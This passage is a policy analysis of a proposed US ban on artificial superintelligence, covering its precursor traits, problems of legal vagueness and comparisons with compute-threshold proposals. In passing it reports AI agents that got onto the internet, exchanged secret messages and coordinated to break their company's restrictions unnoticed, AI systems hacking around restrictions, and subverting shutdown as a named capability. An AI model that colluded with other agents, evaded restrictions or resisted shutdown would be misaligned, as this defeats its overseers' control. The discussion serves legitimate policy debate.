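The summary's first test also covers a system that "can easily be modified to exhibit" the forbidden abilities. President Biden's 2023 executive order used similar wording in its reporting rules to cover models whose safeguards someone could remove.

AI systems can improve in ways their developers do not control. Suppose a company sells a model that is worse than people at long projects. A customer links twenty copies of it, gives them a shared memory and a search tool, and within a week finds that the group outperforms a human team. The customer spent little money and never retrained the model, so the change was arguably easy. Under a ban, prosecutors could argue that a developer that failed to foresee this had built superintelligence, whereas under Biden's order the developer would at worst have failed to file a report.

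### The precursor traits

Most of the bill's immediate effect would come from its list of precursors. Del Schlangen reports in the libertarian magazine Reason that the bill defines a precursor characteristic as one that "could lead to" superintelligence and lists six. The bill would bar anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system that displays even one of them, and would bar companies from using such a system internally.

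Together, Reason and Roll Call describe five of the six traits. The table lists each trait alongside what the sponsors have said about existing AI, with an assessment of whether a model like GPT-6 Astra would have it.

| Precursor trait | Sponsors' account of today's AI | Does a model like Astra have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Can automate or greatly accelerate AI research | It "can automate research to build smarter AI" | Yes, on the sponsors' account |
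| Can get around restrictions to hack into computers | It can do this, and several companies' systems have | Yes |
| Can help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons | People have used AI to create new viruses | Disputable |
| Can deceive humans | OpenAI's agents exchanged secret messages | Almost certainly |
| Can modify its own functions | No direct example | Depends on what counts as a function |

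The evidence on hacking is the strongest because of the UK AI Security Institute's tests of Astra. The virus example is weaker because the press release does not identify the AI system and presents the new viruses as a sign of how AI could help weapons makers, not as weapons themselves.

As an example of deception, the sponsors cite an incident in July in which more than 1,000 OpenAI agents got onto the internet, sent each other tens of thousands of messages and coordinated to break the company's restrictions. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice. But a prosecutor could bring a case over something much less serious, because any model that can write a convincing fraudulent email or bluff at poker has the capacity to deceive humans. If the ban applies only to models that tend to deceive people without being asked, developers could at least test for that, but a ban on the capacity alone would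 cover nearly every chatbot.

An agent can already rewrite the instructions it works from or add a tool to its own software. A definition should specify whether that counts as modifying its "functions", or whether only a change to the model's internal numbers does. The 3 September announcement also named subverting shutdown commands as a banned ability, which may be the sixth trait. None of the incidents it describes involved a system that resisted being switched off.

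The word "possess" extends the ban well beyond AI laboratories. Anyone can download an open model, and a hobbyist who downloads a deceptive one possesses a system with a precursor trait.

### Is the ban on existing AI a mistake?

Schlangen's central objection is that the bill would outlaw systems that, by the sponsors' own description, leading laboratories are developing today. He accepts that people could argue over what "greatly" accelerating research means. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in an earlier period, and attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research. If so, AI alone had raised the pace by more than half, and readers could disagree about whether that is "greatly". But Schlangen notes that the bill also forbids systems that "automate" research,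 a test that does not depend on the meaning of "greatly".

The sponsors would probably answer that they meant to ban such systems. When Casar announced the bill, he said Congress should "immediately ban AI systems too powerful to control", and the announcement presented the bill as a response to recent escapes and break-ins. Banning a product already in use has a precedent in the cluster munition convention, but that treaty also gave armies five specific tests for checking their stocks.

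The rest of the bill fits this answer less well. A pause on advanced AI, followed by charters, makes sense only if some advanced systems are lawful. If every leading model already has a precursor trait, the permanent ban covers them all and the department has no leading models to charter. Casar has also said the bill would not pause all AI and he is excited about medical breakthroughs.

One provision might reconcile the two parts. According to the summary, the department would supervise "the removal of dangerous capabilities", so a developer could perhaps remove the banned traits and then apply for a charter. That would work for traits engineers can isolate. But it is hard to see how they could remove the capacity to help with AI research from a model that is good at mathematics and programming, because AI research is largely mathematics and programming.

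### Twenty years for a borderline case

The Supreme Court's rulings against vague criminal laws in *Dimaya* and *Davis* build on *Johnson v. United States* (2015), which is closely relevant to this bill. In *Johnson*, the Court struck down a clause that lengthened prison sentences for people with earlier convictions for crimes that carried a "serious potential risk" of injury. The clause was too vague because judges had to estimate the risk in an imagined typical version of the crime and had no reliable way to do so. The Court said it did not doubt laws under which a jury judges the risk in what a defendant actually did.

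Parts of the bill look safe by that standard, because a jury can hear evidence that a particular model broke into a particular computer. The disempowerment test looks much weaker, because jurors would have to decide whether a system could defeat the world's governments when it had never done so. The phrase "could lead to" superintelligence would also require them to judge something imaginary, although the list of six traits makes this less of a problem.

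A requirement that the defendant acted knowingly often keeps a vague law from being struck down, because people who know they are doing what the law forbids can hardly complain that they weren't warned. This bill offers less of that protection because, as Schlangen points out, its criminal penalties also cover reckless violations. American law usually treats people as reckless if they are aware of a substantial and unjustifiable risk and act anyway.

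That standard could punish careful developers. Under the bill, an announcement like OpenAI's in August about Astra's hacking ability would be useful evidence that executives knew of the risk. A rival that had run no tests would have no such document. I expect company lawyers would quickly notice this and advise against the testing that the bill's supporters most want.

Courts may also read an unclear criminal law in the defendant's favour. The vague terms that alarm opponents could therefore protect a company that litigates a borderline case for years, while frightening smaller developers who cannot afford to.

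The sponsors compare their penalties to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Federal law defines an atomic weapon partly by its "principal purpose", which is no more exact than much of the Sanders bill. But the law also separately controls plutonium and enriched uranium, which a laboratory can identify. And while nobody makes an atomic bomb by accident, a company trying to build a better programming assistant may well produce a model with a banned trait.

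A closer precedent is the 1994 federal ban on assault weapons, which defined many of them by features such as a folding stock or a bayonet mount. Gun makers could tell what was illegal, so they removed a feature or two and went on selling very similar rifles. The AI bill's traits describe what a system can do, which makes them harder to design around but also gives developers less warning of whether a system will be illegal.

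*Support the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a petition on the campaigning site Resistbot, responds to the complaint about definitions. It admits that the meaning of superintelligence is contested, but credits the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy with the argument that laws often regulate categories whose boundaries need expert interpretation. It adds that by the time anybody can prove a system is superintelligent, it may be too late to act. Both points are good arguments for having a regulator rule on a system before a company trains it, but weaker ones for letting a jury decide afterwards. The bill could include both procedures if it protected a developer that had asked the department and followed its answer.

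### Technical boundaries

The Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal tried to rely less on a description of superintelligence in an earlier Senate bill, S. 2938, which they introduced in 2025. It applies to systems trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, though the energy secretary could write a different definition if Congress approved it, according to Congress Docket, a site that summarises legislation. The bill also includes a definition of superintelligence, which requires both superhuman cognitive performance and the ability to operate autonomously for a long time. This would exclude a brilliant model that only answers questions. The bill concentrates on testing advanced systems, so its sponsors had less need to settle exactly where superintelligence begins.

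The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that has long warned about superintelligence, went further in a draft international agreement of November 2025. The draft would prohibit new training runs above 10²⁴ operations, allow those between 10²² and 10²⁴ only under monitoring, and have governments track the chips. Training DeepSeek-V3, which took 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, would have been illegal under this limit but falls below the Sanders bill's threshold for a pause.

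Under MIRI's computing limit, developers know clearly what is prohibited, and inspectors can check compliance without judging how capable a model is. The limit also prohibits many models that nobody considers superintelligent, because the drafters wanted a wide margin of safety. A fixed limit would become less safe as researchers learned to build more capable models with the same amount of computing. The draft therefore also restricts research that would bring superintelligence closer, but the drafters had to define that research in words rather than by an amount of computing.

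In Britain, the campaign group ControlAI drafted a bill with a structure closer to the American one, with help from the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg. The *UK ASI Draft Bill* would prohibit superintelligence and "monitor and restrict" its precursors. The Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced it in Parliament as a private member's bill, a type that very rarely becomes law, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*.

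### From 71,000 signatures to two sponsors

The bill came from two progressives, whereas the 2025 statement had attracted people from Steve Bannon to Susan Rice. Several current employees of AI companies endorsed the bill, according to an Associated Press report in Fortune, *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026). They included Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, and Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind who was speaking for himself and considered an "existential catastrophe" the most likely outcome of the current path. By endorsing a bill that could dissolve their employers, they took more of a risk than most signatories of an open letter.

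Bannon and Sanders had attended the same AI conference the week before, so the cross-party worry that produced the statement had not gone away. But according to the report, the bill was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress.

Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, said the sponsors "deserve credit for taking superintelligence seriously" but called for "a more measured approach". Roll Call reported that he did not endorse the ban. He did not cite the bill's definitions as a reason. Three weeks earlier, he had written that President Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, should reach an enforceable, verifiable deal. Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the technology industry, opposed a compulsory American pause without an international agreement. The bill directs the new department to pursue such agreements with the State Department, but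 the American pause would not depend on them.

The bill's reception is consistent with Dean Ball's prediction that support for a ban would shrink once somebody wrote a workable version. But it is a poor test of that prediction, because the list of endorsers doesn't show how many people the wording put off. FLI had a year to collect signatures, while the bill was new. The bill also combined the ban with a cabinet department, a pause and prison sentences, and conservatives who dislike Sanders had a reason not to endorse it whatever the text said.

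The day before Sanders and Casar unveiled the bill, Trump told the UN General Assembly that he would call AI "superintelligence", because "artificial" made it sound fake. He also said, "Whoever wins superintelligence wins". A court would follow a statute's own definition rather than the president's usage.

### "Ban RSI"

By November Casar was promoting a narrower proposal to ban recursive self-improvement (RSI). He posted "Ban RSI" and told the podcast *Machine Gods* that a "skinny bill" against it would be "a really important priority" for the next Congress. He thought it might win Republican support. A bill without a new department or a general pause would remove some reasons for voting no.

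The ban would not remove the problem of definition. When the interviewer asked how it would work, Casar pointed to the existing bill, which uses "recursive self-improvement" once and never defines it. The closest thing to a definition is the precursor about automating or accelerating AI research.

A hypothetical laboratory could automate its research in four stages. In the first, engineers accept an AI assistant's suggestions as they write training code. In the second, AI agents run experiments overnight that the engineers chose. In the third, the agents choose the experiments and a manager approves each large training run. In the fourth, the agents design, train and deploy the next model without human approval. Nearly everyone would call the fourth stage recursive self-improvement, but the words "greatly accelerate" could also cover the second, and perhaps the first.

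A ban that began at the fourth stage would be easier to pass, because companies could keep most of what they do now. But companies could easily evade it by having a manager click "approve", a weakness it shares with the red lines campaign's example about "explicit human authorization". A ban that began at the second stage would slow the laboratories immediately, and they would fight it about as hard as the full bill. Casar can leave the choice open while he looks for Republican votes, but a criminal statute has to specify the stage at which the ban begins.
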